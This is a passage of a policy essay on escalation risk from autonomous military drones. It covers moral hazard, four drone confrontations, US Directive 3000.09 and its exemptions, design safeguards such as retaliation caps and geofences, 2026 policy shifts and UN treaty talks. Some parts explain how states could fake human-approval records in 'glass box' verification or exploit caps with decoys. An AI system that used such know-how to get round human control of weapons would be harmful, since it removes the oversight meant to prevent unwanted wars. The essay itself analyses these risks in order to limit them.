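The main objection to this argument is moral hazard, the tendency to take greater risks when someone else, or only a machine, bears the consequences. Jonathan Panter, a former US naval officer, applied the idea to uncrewed ships in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* (2023). A navy that thinks an uncrewed ship is unlikely to provoke a fight may send it closer to a rival's coast or defences. The rival may then conclude that an attack is coming.

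Panter also doubts that a navy could treat the loss of such a ship as just a lost machine. Uncrewed vessels will often scout for a larger fleet, so destroying them could blind the fleet at the start of a war. Some vessels that look empty will also have small crews for years to come, so an attacker could kill several people while believing it had chosen the mild option.

A country could use autonomy to make a threat more convincing. Panter describes a government that sends vessels through a blockade with no way to recall them, so that only the other side can prevent a clash. An operator with a working radio link could turn the ships back, but a rival may not be able to tell whether such a link exists.

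Philip Tracy applies the objection to drones, arguing in The Forge (February 2026) that they encourage leaders to cross limits that both sides had respected. The Forge is a website of Australia's defence department, but Tracy's views are his own. CNA, a US research organisation, likewise concludes in *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* that governments may be more willing to escalate deliberately when none of their own people are at risk.

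Some of the best evidence for moral hazard comes from Lin-Greenberg's dissertation. He told the 78 officers that an armed aircraft was approaching a coalition base in the Middle East and not answering the radio. 51.3% thought it appropriate to shoot the aircraft down when it was a drone, but only 10.3% did when it was a crewed attack aircraft behaving the same way. Lin-Greenberg had predicted this difference, because officers who would not retaliate strongly over the loss of a drone may assume that the enemy would not either.

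Combining this answer with the earlier survey gives a rough estimate of the two effects together. Suppose a government shoots down approaching aircraft as often as these officers recommended, and the aircraft's owner orders an airstrike as often as the officers in the other survey did. About 6% of approaches by crewed aircraft would then lead to an airstrike (0.103 × 0.571), assuming the pilot dies whenever one is shot down, compared with about 11% of approaches by drones (0.513 × 0.211). These figures are not forecasts, because the surveys described different situations and a share of officers is not the probability that a government will act. But they show how losing a drone could provoke less retaliation than losing a pilot, even if flying drones led to more retaliation overall. The total would grow further if governments also flew drones more often than crewed aircraft.

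Restraint and moral hazard can therefore both be real. Lin-Greenberg expects more confrontations but thinks most will stay small, which Panter and Tracy doubt. The surveys cannot resolve this disagreement because respondents judge one incident at a time.

### Four confrontations

On 10 February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel destroyed it. According to Tracy, Israeli leaders thought that shooting it down would not deter further flights, so they attacked the Syrian airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16. Israel responded with strikes on Syrian air defences and on military positions near Damascus, and the exchange stopped after Russia intervened.

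Tracy calls this uncontrolled escalation caused by moral hazard, because he thinks it highly unlikely that Iran would have risked a crewed aircraft in the same way. He may be right, but he is guessing about Iranian thinking. He does not mention any Iranian retaliation for the lost drone. Israel retaliated for the intrusion, then struck more widely after losing a crewed jet. The shootdown fits Lin-Greenberg's prediction that governments will use force more readily against an intruding drone than against a crewed aircraft, and the wider strikes fit his claim that losing a crewed aircraft provokes a harsher response. But he expects clashes over drones to stay small, and the attack on the airbase made this one grow despite restraint by the side that lost the drone.

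In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Global Hawk drone on a surveillance flight near the Strait of Hormuz. Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. Tracy attributes the cancellation to concerns about escalation and proportionality. The United States instead carried out cyberattacks, which he says targeted Iranian radar installations and missile batteries. Neither he nor Lin-Greenberg describes an Iranian response to the cyberattacks.

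Both sides cite this case as support. Tracy says Iran shot at the drone because it expected little response, and that the cyberattacks proved it wrong. Lin-Greenberg counts the cyberattacks as restraint because they replaced an airstrike. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) goes further and argues that the incident stopped short of a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's remark that a crew would have made "a big, big difference" supports this reading.

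Tracy's claim that Iran miscalculated is less convincing. Iran destroyed an expensive aircraft and suffered no airstrike, which is close to what he says its leaders expected. However, an airstrike was within an hour of happening and was avoided only because one person changed his mind, so the outcome is weak evidence that a lost drone will reliably produce a mild response.

On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighter jets intercepted a US MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. As they tried to dump fuel on its sensors, one jet struck the drone, breaking its propeller and bringing it down. The United States did not respond with military force, and the confrontation ended.

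Panter thinks the Russians probably understood that wrecking a drone would not lead to war. If so, there was moral hazard, because the prospect of American restraint encouraged the manoeuvre that destroyed the Reaper. He contrasts the collision with an incident in late 2022, when Russian aircraft nearly shot down a British reconnaissance plane with people aboard, apparently after a miscommunication. Officials later said that losing the British plane could have had severe consequences. American restraint after the Reaper collision also supports the argument that losing a drone makes retaliation milder.

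**India and Pakistan, 2025.** The capture of a pilot had already made a crisis between these countries more dangerous in 2019. That February, India bombed a suspected militant camp in Pakistan after an attack on Indian troops. Pakistan then shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot. According to reports that Lin-Greenberg cites, India threatened missile strikes, but Pakistan released the pilot before India carried out any.

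The fighting in May 2025 involved many more drones. India struck sites in Pakistan on 7 May in retaliation for the killing of 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April. Over the next few days both countries sent drones across the border, and each said it had shot down many of the other's. By 10 May they were attacking each other's air bases with missiles, and they agreed to a ceasefire that day.

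Losing drones did not keep this conflict limited to drones. But the conflict doesn't show that drones caused the escalation, because people had died before the drone exchanges began and both countries were also using missiles, artillery and crewed jets. There is no comparable crisis without drones to show whether the fighting would otherwise have been milder or worse.

In all these cases, outsiders have to infer why leaders acted as they did. Tracy chose his three incidents to illustrate an argument, as Lin-Greenberg did with the two Russian aircraft. A fair test would also count the drone flights and shootdowns that attracted little attention because nothing followed. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* found in 2018 that the effects of drones on escalation were neither well nor consistently understood, and much of that uncertainty remains even with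 these cases.

### If software decides

In the wargames, the surveys and the four confrontations, people decided whether to retaliate. The drones were remotely piloted or followed human instructions, and none of them autonomously started a counter-attack in response to another drone's actions. Lin-Greenberg's evidence therefore concerns how people react to losing drones. He told Dizikes that what happens as drones become more autonomous is still an open question.

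Software does not get angry, which removes one of his two reasons for retaliation, but it can still be programmed to fire back. If its instructions tell it to attack any launcher that shoots at its own side, it will do so whether the launcher hit a crewed plane or an empty drone. People are restrained partly because they notice that nobody died. To show the same restraint, an autonomous system would need a rule that takes deaths into account and a reliable way to tell whether anyone had died.

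Automation could remove the time to reconsider that led to restraint in the 2019 case. Trump first ordered a strike, and a system that carried out the order immediately would have hit Iran before he changed his mind. The wargame teams also had half an hour to consider options and reject them. Two swarms in a flash war might exchange several rounds of fire before anyone began that discussion.

The number of drones lost also matters. Each wargame team lost one aircraft, whereas a clash between swarms could destroy dozens within minutes. Losses on that scale would bring a government closer to the limit Lin-Greenberg set for his theory, the point at which repeated losses make it harder for the country to fight. Cheap drones and large reserves would help it absorb the losses, but a country with a small force might feel it had to respond quickly.

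His findings are most likely to apply to autonomous drones if the drones fight only each other and people decide how to respond. Leaders who learn that a border clash has destroyed 20 drones and killed nobody could treat it much as the wargame teams treated the loss of the Predator. But if one of the drones had attacked a barracks or a bus and killed people, the victims' government would have deaths to avenge and would no longer care much that the drone had no crew.

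Where people cannot decide in time, programmers would have to build the restraint into the drones beforehand. They could let the drones evade an attack and report losses, but require a person's order before the drones struck a base or a launch crew. The officers in the wargames worried that a rival would exploit a failure to respond, and a rival that learned of this rule could exploit it in the same way. A government might then choose a harsher rule to protect its drones, and lose the restraint that made drones seem safer.

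## The argument that design, testing and command can contain the risk

Many military officials accept that autonomous drones could attack the wrong target or start a fight nobody ordered. They think armed forces can contain this danger by limiting what the software may do, testing it before use and holding commanders responsible for it. The United States has based its policy on this view since it issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The directive sets conditions for autonomous weapons but does not ban them.

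### The military case for autonomy

A soldier who expects to be shot at any moment may mistake a farmer for an enemy and fire. A drone feels no fear and has no life to lose, so its owner can program it to wait for better evidence, even if the enemy sometimes destroys it while it waits. However, the people who program drones can be afraid, and in Altmann and Sauer's scenario the drones fire early because their programmers feared losing them.

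Defence against a mass attack gives a stronger reason for letting software decide. If 60 drones approached a base at 60 kilometres an hour and the defenders could identify them from two kilometres away, a single operator would have two minutes to deal with all of them, or two seconds for each. Software could assign an interceptor to every drone at once.

Officials also fear losing to a less cautious enemy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders US agencies to adopt AI faster, asserts that competitors use the technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum gives no examples, though Russia's V2U drone would fit the description.

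It is harder to show that a country would lose a war by keeping people in control. In the Carnegie Endowment study *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) found that AI had significantly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran but had not brought strategic success. Faster attacks therefore do not guarantee victory, although those systems mostly helped people process data and are only a loose guide to how a swarm would perform against piloted drones.

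### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. The US government explained in 2018 that the right level could differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A commander who chose a stretch of sea, a type of enemy vessel and a two-hour period might therefore meet the requirement even if software chose the individual vessels to attack.

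A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing.

Testing must give enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their methods to defeat it. This standard is hard to meet when the enemy's software is secret. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and retest the weapon after software changes. Before the weapon enters service, they must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

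Other requirements are meant to prevent unintended engagements. Designers must protect the weapon against tampering and hacking, show operators what it is doing, and give them clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive lists jamming, decoys, coding errors and human mistakes among the possible causes of failure. It requires the department to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level.

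These rules deal with attacks on targets that nobody meant to attack, but do much less about retaliation that works as planned. In the earlier border clash example, country A's drones responded to a wind-blown surveillance drone by hitting its launch crew in country B, and B's drones struck back. Every drone hit what its government had set it to hit, so engineers applying the directive would find no unintended engagement to fix. The directive does not mention escalation, which it leaves to commanders and their rules of engagement, the orders that define when units may use force.

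### Senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, decide at both stages. The under secretary for research joins them at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. A substantial change to a weapon's software, missions or targets, or to the enemy countermeasures it is likely to face, requires a new review.

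The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or mass attacks;
- weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

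Weapons in the second and third groups may target only equipment, and an operator must be able to stop them. All exempt weapons must still go through testing and a legal review.

The third exemption matters most for two opposing drone forces. It would cover an armed escort that protected a group of US drones by automatically shooting at attacking drones while an operator watched. The senior officials would not have to review the escort, although it could well be the first weapon to exchange fire with an enemy swarm.

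The wording also leaves unclear what the escort could attack. The exemption for bases and crewed vehicles covers only "local defense" to intercept an attack. The exemption for protecting drones isn't limited to local defense or to interception, so a lawyer could argue that it covers a strike on the unoccupied launcher the attackers came from.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the department to report any such waiver.

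Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 revision had turned a vague review into a procedure officials could follow, without adding major new limits. But Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, warns that the revision could make these weapons easier to develop.

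Little is public about how the review works in practice, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever stopped a dangerous design. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the review, according to a report cited by Human Rights Watch. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons.

### Changes ordered in 2026

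The 2023 text was still in force in June 2026, when President Trump ordered a new version. He signed NSPM-11 on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

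The memorandum calls for reliable, controllable AI that respects the chain of command, but it does not specify which of the directive's safeguards should stay. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which would be hard to provide for a drone with no radio.

### Design measures that could stop an escalation

Designers could build several kinds of restraint into an autonomous drone. The directive requires limits of time and area, and it makes some exemptions depend on the type of target. It does not require a cap on retaliation, automatic withdrawal when contact is lost, or separate permission to return fire and to pursue. The border clash between A and B helps show what each measure could do.

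**Limits of area and time.** A geographic limit keeps fighting from spreading to new territory by confining a drone's attacks to a preset area. If A's drones could hit only targets inside A, they would still have shot down the intruder but would not have attacked the launch crew across the border. The limit has to cover the target's position as well as the drone's, because otherwise a drone could fire across the border from its own side.

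A time limit ends a drone's permission to attack after a set period. It prevents drones launched during a crisis from hunting for targets after leaders have agreed to stop. This matters most for drones without a radio.

An enemy that learned these limits could place its launchers just outside the boundary or wait for the time limit to expire. The geographic limit also depends on accurate navigation. If jamming disrupts the drone's navigation, it could attack on the wrong side of the border while its software still showed it on its own side.

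**Target classes.** Designers can restrict a drone to certain kinds of target, such as other drones. This prevents escalation from destroying machines to killing people. Lin-Greenberg's evidence suggests that governments retaliate more harshly when people are killed. With this restriction, A's drones in the border clash could have attacked the intruder but not its crew.

A rule that allows attacks only on equipment would give weaker protection. A lorry is equipment even when someone is driving it, so the rule would have to allow attacks only on equipment with nobody inside, and the software would have to recognise it reliably. Under such a rule, the enemy's crews would survive and could keep launching drones, and the enemy could put people aboard vehicles it wanted to protect.

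A cap on retaliation limits how many attacks the software can make before a person has to authorise more. If two opposing governments each set a cap of ten, their drones could make at most 20 attacks in total before one of the governments had to decide whether to continue. The cap does not prevent the first mistake, but it stops the software from continuing the exchange indefinitely. Designers could also cap the severity of a response, for example by allowing drones to destroy an intruder but not the base it came from.

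An enemy could exploit a cap of ten engagements by sending ten cheap decoys before the real attack. A defender could avoid this by counting only strikes on launchers and bases toward the cap and leaving interceptions unlimited, but two swarms could still destroy each other without a human decision.

Jamming can also make a limit on a swarm's total attacks fail, because the drones have to communicate to keep a shared count. If the limit were ten and 50 drones lost contact with one another, each could make ten attacks, for a total of 500. Giving each drone its own small allowance before launch would prevent this, though some drones would run out while others still had attacks left.

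A drone can be designed to turn back or land by default when it loses contact with its operator. This stops an attack from continuing after people can no longer call it off. The directive does not require this default. Under its general rules, a drone that has lost contact can continue if it stays within the commander's limits, although a weapon that relies on one of the exemptions for supervised defence needs an operator who can intervene.

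Requiring drones to return home whenever they lose contact would probably reduce military effectiveness more than any other safeguard in a war like the one in Ukraine, because any enemy with a jammer could then defend itself cheaply. A compromise would allow a drone to finish an attack on a target that a person had already selected but not to choose a new one. Many drones in Ukraine already work this way.

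One measure lets a drone shoot back at an attacker but requires a person's permission before the drone chases the attacker or strikes the place it came from. This prevents a shift from defence to counter-attack without human approval. A's software could still have dealt with the intruder at once, but the strike on the launch crew would have had to wait for an officer, who might have learned about the wind.

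An enemy could attack, withdraw to safety and come back with more drones. Israeli leaders doubted in 2018 that shooting down drones would deter more of them. Commanders who share that doubt will resent having to ask permission, especially if the launch crew drives away while they wait. The software also needs a definition of pursuit, since a drone may have to follow its attacker for a short distance just to hit it.

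These measures would work better in the border clash than in Altmann and Sauer's crisis between two swarms. In the swarm crisis, both swarms are already in the permitted area, their targets are drones, and the second swarm is only returning fire. A cap that covered return fire would limit the exchange. The other measures would mainly keep it from spreading to bases and people.

### Pressure to relax human control

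British defence officials may drop the requirement that people always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. One official said that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are debating similar changes. The article does not describe what safeguards would replace the British requirement. Letting drones choose targets while a human supervisor can still recall them by radio would be a much smaller change than using drones that nobody can recall.

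In April 2026, the US military revised its guidance on choosing targets without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance envisages a move from systems in which people start an action to systems in which AI starts it and people monitor. It says the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and acknowledges the need for clear ethical rules but does not provide them.

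A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may accurately describe current practice, but Directive 3000.09 permits more autonomy than that.

Some of the pressure comes from faster approvals. In September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to introduce counter-drone weapons more quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once officials have the information they need. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, and officials will issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The order does not change the rules for using the weapons in operations. Delay can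 kill people when drones are attacking a base, but an interim approval puts a weapon into service before all its paperwork is finished.

Two days after signing that order, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command should reach its first stage of readiness by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the army wants to speed up work on autonomous "fires", its term for weapons such as artillery and rockets, and field them by the 2028 fiscal year.

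The project's leaders wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems to expand and which to cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Such trials could expose unreliable drones early. But a drone that turns back when it loses contact will destroy fewer targets than one that carries on, so it would probably lose a competition that counted only hits. Restraint would be an advantage only if the judges penalised drones for unintended engagements and for exceeding their limits.

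Companies have also tried to set limits. Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon, wanted its contract to rule out the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use it for any purpose it considered lawful. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic sued after Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk and Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using its chatbot. Under NSPM-11, agencies must now make sure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on for their missions, or prevent its use.

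For now, practical obstacles slow the shift to autonomy. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, found that American drones still need a lot of pilot involvement. The military's habits, slow politics and bureaucracy, and a weakened industrial base also delay adoption. Mass production would require alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives do not yet exist.

Only some of these obstacles make drones safer. A shortage of components limits the number of drones but doesn't improve their software. Steckler therefore recommends modernising testing and oversight instead of removing them, and investing more in test environments and in teams that try to make the systems fail. He also expects a total war against an equal opponent to reduce most of the obstacles, partly because officials would streamline reviews. The checks would then be weakest in the kind of war where two large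 autonomous forces are most likely to meet.

### Whether restraint would survive a war

Critics object that armies will abandon any restraint that makes them lose battles. The race for speed that Altmann and Sauer describe would push armies to do so, and an enemy could exploit each of the design measures. Ukraine's rule on verifying targets is still in force after more than four years of full-scale war, which is evidence that armies don't abandon such rules quickly, although officials there are reportedly discussing a looser one.

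Supporters of the approach reply that restraint often helps the army that practises it. A drone that attacks on poor evidence may kill troops on its own side, and soldiers stop using weapons they do not trust, as the US military did with the Patriot in Iraq. Steckler argues that trust will determine how widely armed forces use AI, and that carelessly delegating lethal decisions to AI could discourage its adoption. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, has urged troops to be very careful about using AI to deliver lethal force.

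This reply is more convincing for some safeguards than for others. Every army has a selfish reason to want drones that recognise its own soldiers and stay in the right area. A cap on retaliation mainly spares the enemy. It also helps the army that adopts it avoid a wider war, but a commander under attack may value that less than another strike. The Patriot case supports only the first kind of safeguard, and the United States was fighting a much weaker opponent at the time.

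A government could also use strict rules before a war and looser ones after it begins. While drones are only patrolling a tense border, a cap or a withdrawal rule has little military downside because there is no battle to lose. This is also when a false alarm could do the most damage, by starting a war that neither government wanted. Deciding when to change the rules is difficult, because a government that expects an attack within hours has a strong reason to loosen them early. If both governments did so at once, their swarms would face each other under wartime rules before either side had fired.

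## The argument that states must agree on limits

A government that keeps its drones under strict rules in a crisis cannot be sure that its rival is doing the same. Many governments and arms control specialists conclude that only an agreement between states can deal with the danger, because it comes from two systems reacting to each other and each government controls only one.

A government acting alone could end a chain of retaliation by ordering its drones never to fire back, but a rival could exploit that order, just as it could exploit a cap on counter-attacks. If both governments accepted the same limit, neither would put itself at a disadvantage by keeping it.

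Altmann and Sauer find precedents for such limits in the Cold War. False warnings of nuclear attack helped persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences and reduce the number of missiles with several warheads, because both kinds of weapon made a first strike more tempting. A later treaty on conventional forces in Europe was meant to make surprise attacks impossible. However, such limits can collapse as relations get worse. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and ended it in 2015.

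### What each kind of limit would do

Altmann and Sauer want a treaty that bans the deployment and use of weapons that take life-and-death decisions out of human hands. The treaty would not ban the underlying technology. States did something similar in 1995, when they banned laser weapons designed to blind soldiers but kept lasers for other uses.

If the treaty required a person to approve every attack, it would interrupt both scenarios described earlier. In the border clash, an officer in country A would have to approve shooting down the wind-blown drone, and then decide separately whether to hit its launch crew. In the crisis between two swarms, a glint of sunlight would set off an alarm instead of a shot. An officer with only seconds to decide might still approve the attack, so the requirement would slow the exchange but might not stop it. The treaty's effect would also depend heavily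 on its exceptions. One proposal that Altmann and Sauer cite discusses exempting defences against incoming missiles, and a broad exemption could let armed drones return fire automatically.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has proposed a narrower ban. It recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature" (ICRC, 2026), which include tanks but not a bridge or civilian lorry that an army is using. Under these rules A's drones could shoot down the intruder but could not hunt its launch crew. Two swarms could still destroy each other, because an armed military drone is a military objective by nature.

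The ICRC also wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Such a ban could do more to prevent a flash war, but only if "unpredictable" covered how a weapon behaves when it encounters enemy software. Otherwise, a drone that behaved consistently on a test range might be allowed.

A moratorium would have the same effect as a ban while it lasted. Altmann and Sauer think a moratorium would be unwise, because civilian companies would keep developing the same technology and a government could easily break the pause. A government that expected war would also have a strong reason to end the moratorium.

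They are no more hopeful about a voluntary code of conduct, which would ask states to follow existing law and review new weapons more carefully. Only a few states carry out legal reviews of their weapons, and none has to share the results. A code might prevent some of the mistaken attacks that start a confrontation, but it would do little about retaliation that works as planned, as in the border clash.

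Altmann and Sauer also consider an agreement among the leading military powers to restrict or forbid encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and to rule out attacks on nuclear weapons. Of the options they discuss, this one addresses escalation most directly. For example, two governments might agree to keep their armed swarms at least ten kilometres apart. If the swarms flew towards each other from that distance, each at 60 kilometres an hour, they would take five minutes to meet. A supervisor with a working radio link could use that time to turn one of them back.

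They doubt that any state with such weapons would agree to give up military capability. They are probably right about wartime, when armies send drones at each other on purpose. A buffer zone along a tense border in peacetime would require states to give up much less capability.

The rule about nuclear weapons would remove only part of the danger Johnson describes. A swarm could obey it and still destroy the air defences that protect a country's nuclear launchers. The country's leaders also could not see the list of forbidden targets in their rival's software, so they might still fear for their arsenal.

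Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested in 2021 that states could agree on how to handle incidents between autonomous systems. Their model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and military aircraft that met at sea. The agreement required crews to avoid collisions, signal what they were doing and refrain from mock attacks, but it did not require either navy to reduce its fleet.

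A similar agreement for drones might set minimum distances and define a radio signal for malfunctioning drones. It might also allow a country to shoot down a stray drone but not to attack the people who launched it. Country B could then have reported that the wind had carried its drone across the border, and A would have lost nothing by waiting for the report. But software needs a rule in advance for deciding whether a strange manoeuvre is an accident, which a ship's captain can judge at the time. An attacker could also fake the malfunction signal, and the agreement would be of little use once a war had started.

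Incident agreements and hotlines are both confidence-building measures, arrangements between rivals that lower the risk of misunderstanding. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A hotline would be too slow for a clash between neighbouring swarms, but it could help leaders keep the clash from spreading, provided their drones had to wait for an order before attacking bases.

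### How to check compliance

Inspectors cannot count autonomous weapons the way they count missiles or tanks, because an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may look identical. Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference may be a single checkbox on an operator's screen. They think no state would let others inspect its software. Even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

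They therefore propose checking attacks afterwards. Under a treaty that required human control, every relevant weapon system would have a tamper-proof recorder, which they call a "glass box" because its design would be public. The system would save its sensor data and the commands exchanged with its operators, from just before it selected a target until the order to attack. The state would keep this record. The glass box would store the time of the attack and a hash, a short code computed from the record. Changing any part of the record would change the hash.

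If another country suspected an illegal attack, it could ask for the record. The accused state would send it, encrypted, to an international monitoring organisation, which could recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in the glass box. A match would show that nobody had altered the record since the attack.

The record could also show whether a command came from the operator's station before the weapon fired. If two swarms had fought and both sides' recorders kept accurate time, investigators could work out which swarm fired first and what its sensors had detected. That could help two governments accept that a battle began because a swarm misread a glint of sunlight. But they would learn this days or weeks later, when their forces might already have struck back many times.

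A matching hash would not prove that the original record was true. A state could write a program that sent an "approve" command whenever the drone found a target, and the glass box would store it as a human decision. Even a real approval would reveal little about how carefully the operator had looked. Someone who approved 40 attacks in a minute would leave 40 valid records, though the timestamps would show how quickly they were approved.

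Records of an attack may also be missing. Most small attack drones destroy themselves when they hit their target, and any recorder on board would probably be lost too. A state could record a remotely piloted drone's attacks at the control station, but Russia's later V2U drones had no radio, so no control station could have recorded theirs. A treaty could treat a missing record as evidence of a violation, but the accused state could blame jamming or damage, or deny that the drone was its own.

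Investigators can sometimes examine a drone's computer without the owner's help, as Ukrainian specialists did with the unencrypted one from the Zaporizhzhia drone. A state that wanted to hide a violation would presumably secure its drones' computers better.

Glass boxes would therefore work best between governments that mostly wanted to comply and needed a way to settle suspicions, and would be much less effective against a government determined to cheat.

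### The states that reject a treaty

Governments set out their objections in September 2026, at a preparatory meeting for a UN conference in Geneva. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an automatic transcript, partly of interpreters' English. Russia's delegate said he did not see "any convincing arguments" for additional preventive restrictions, because international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, already applies in full. He accepted the need for human control, but said its forms "should be left up to states to decide". He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

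Russia's argument is somewhat convincing on harm to civilians, because existing law already forbids attacks on them, whatever weapon an army uses. The argument is much less convincing on retaliation between machines. Two drone swarms could fight over an empty field without breaking any rule that protects civilians, and the battle could still start a war.

Türkiye had told the group of experts preparing the text that their work should "neither serve as a step towards nor constitute the basis for" a binding instrument. According to another United Nations transcript, it also objected to any reading that would require states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". Glass boxes would not require a state to share its source code, but a rival could learn something from the sensor records about how a weapon recognises its targets.

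India warned against the "stigmatization of emerging technologies" and said that states "inhabit different security realities". The United States wanted several more years of technical work. As a "confidence building and transparency measure", it proposed that states voluntarily describe how they apply the law to these weapons. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that by November the United States was proposing non-binding guidelines, to be drafted over five years. At a summit that month, President Trump said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI.

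Singapore's objection is harder to answer. Its delegate also hoped for binding rules but said that a premature treaty "would not be the gold standard that the world requires", because it would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

Supporters of a treaty replied mainly that the discussion had gone on long enough. Norway said negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements while they wrote the treaty: "We just needed a starting point, and now we have one." Ireland said that after more than ten years of talks, further conceptual discussions were no longer appropriate. Austria feared that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in November that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian.

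None of these replies fully answers Singapore's point. A treaty without the major powers could still protect some civilians, because it would bind the countries that joined and might make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere. But it could not stop retaliation between two forces whose governments had both refused to sign. If only one had signed, that government would be restraining itself alone. An agreement between two rivals with drone swarms would do more to reduce the risk of a flash war than a treaty signed by many countries that have none.

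### What the Geneva talks have produced

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

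The report contains the group's first agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. In August, ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken or narrow the definition. Just before the group adopted the report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers intended. It also covers a weapon that picks individual targets from a category that people have chosen. A drone sent to look for "military vehicles" would count, but not one sent against a particular formation that people have already identified.

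The group also agreed that people must exercise control and judgment so that attacks comply with the law, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. But several delegations complained that the strongest passages had been cut in the final days. Brazil, Norway and Ireland regretted the loss of references to predictability, reliability and traceability. RBC-Ukraine reported that US and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before an attack.

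Two of these losses bear directly on retaliation. A duty to make weapons traceable would have given negotiators a basis for something like the glass box, and a duty to make weapons predictable might have led them to ask how the weapons behave against an opposing swarm. The text is not binding, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that it allows autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection". If self-protection includes shooting back, the second swarm in Altmann and Sauer's scenario could continue the battle while complying with the text.

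In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the five that voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The resolution does not oblige anyone to negotiate, and its opponents include several of the countries most likely to use autonomous drones.

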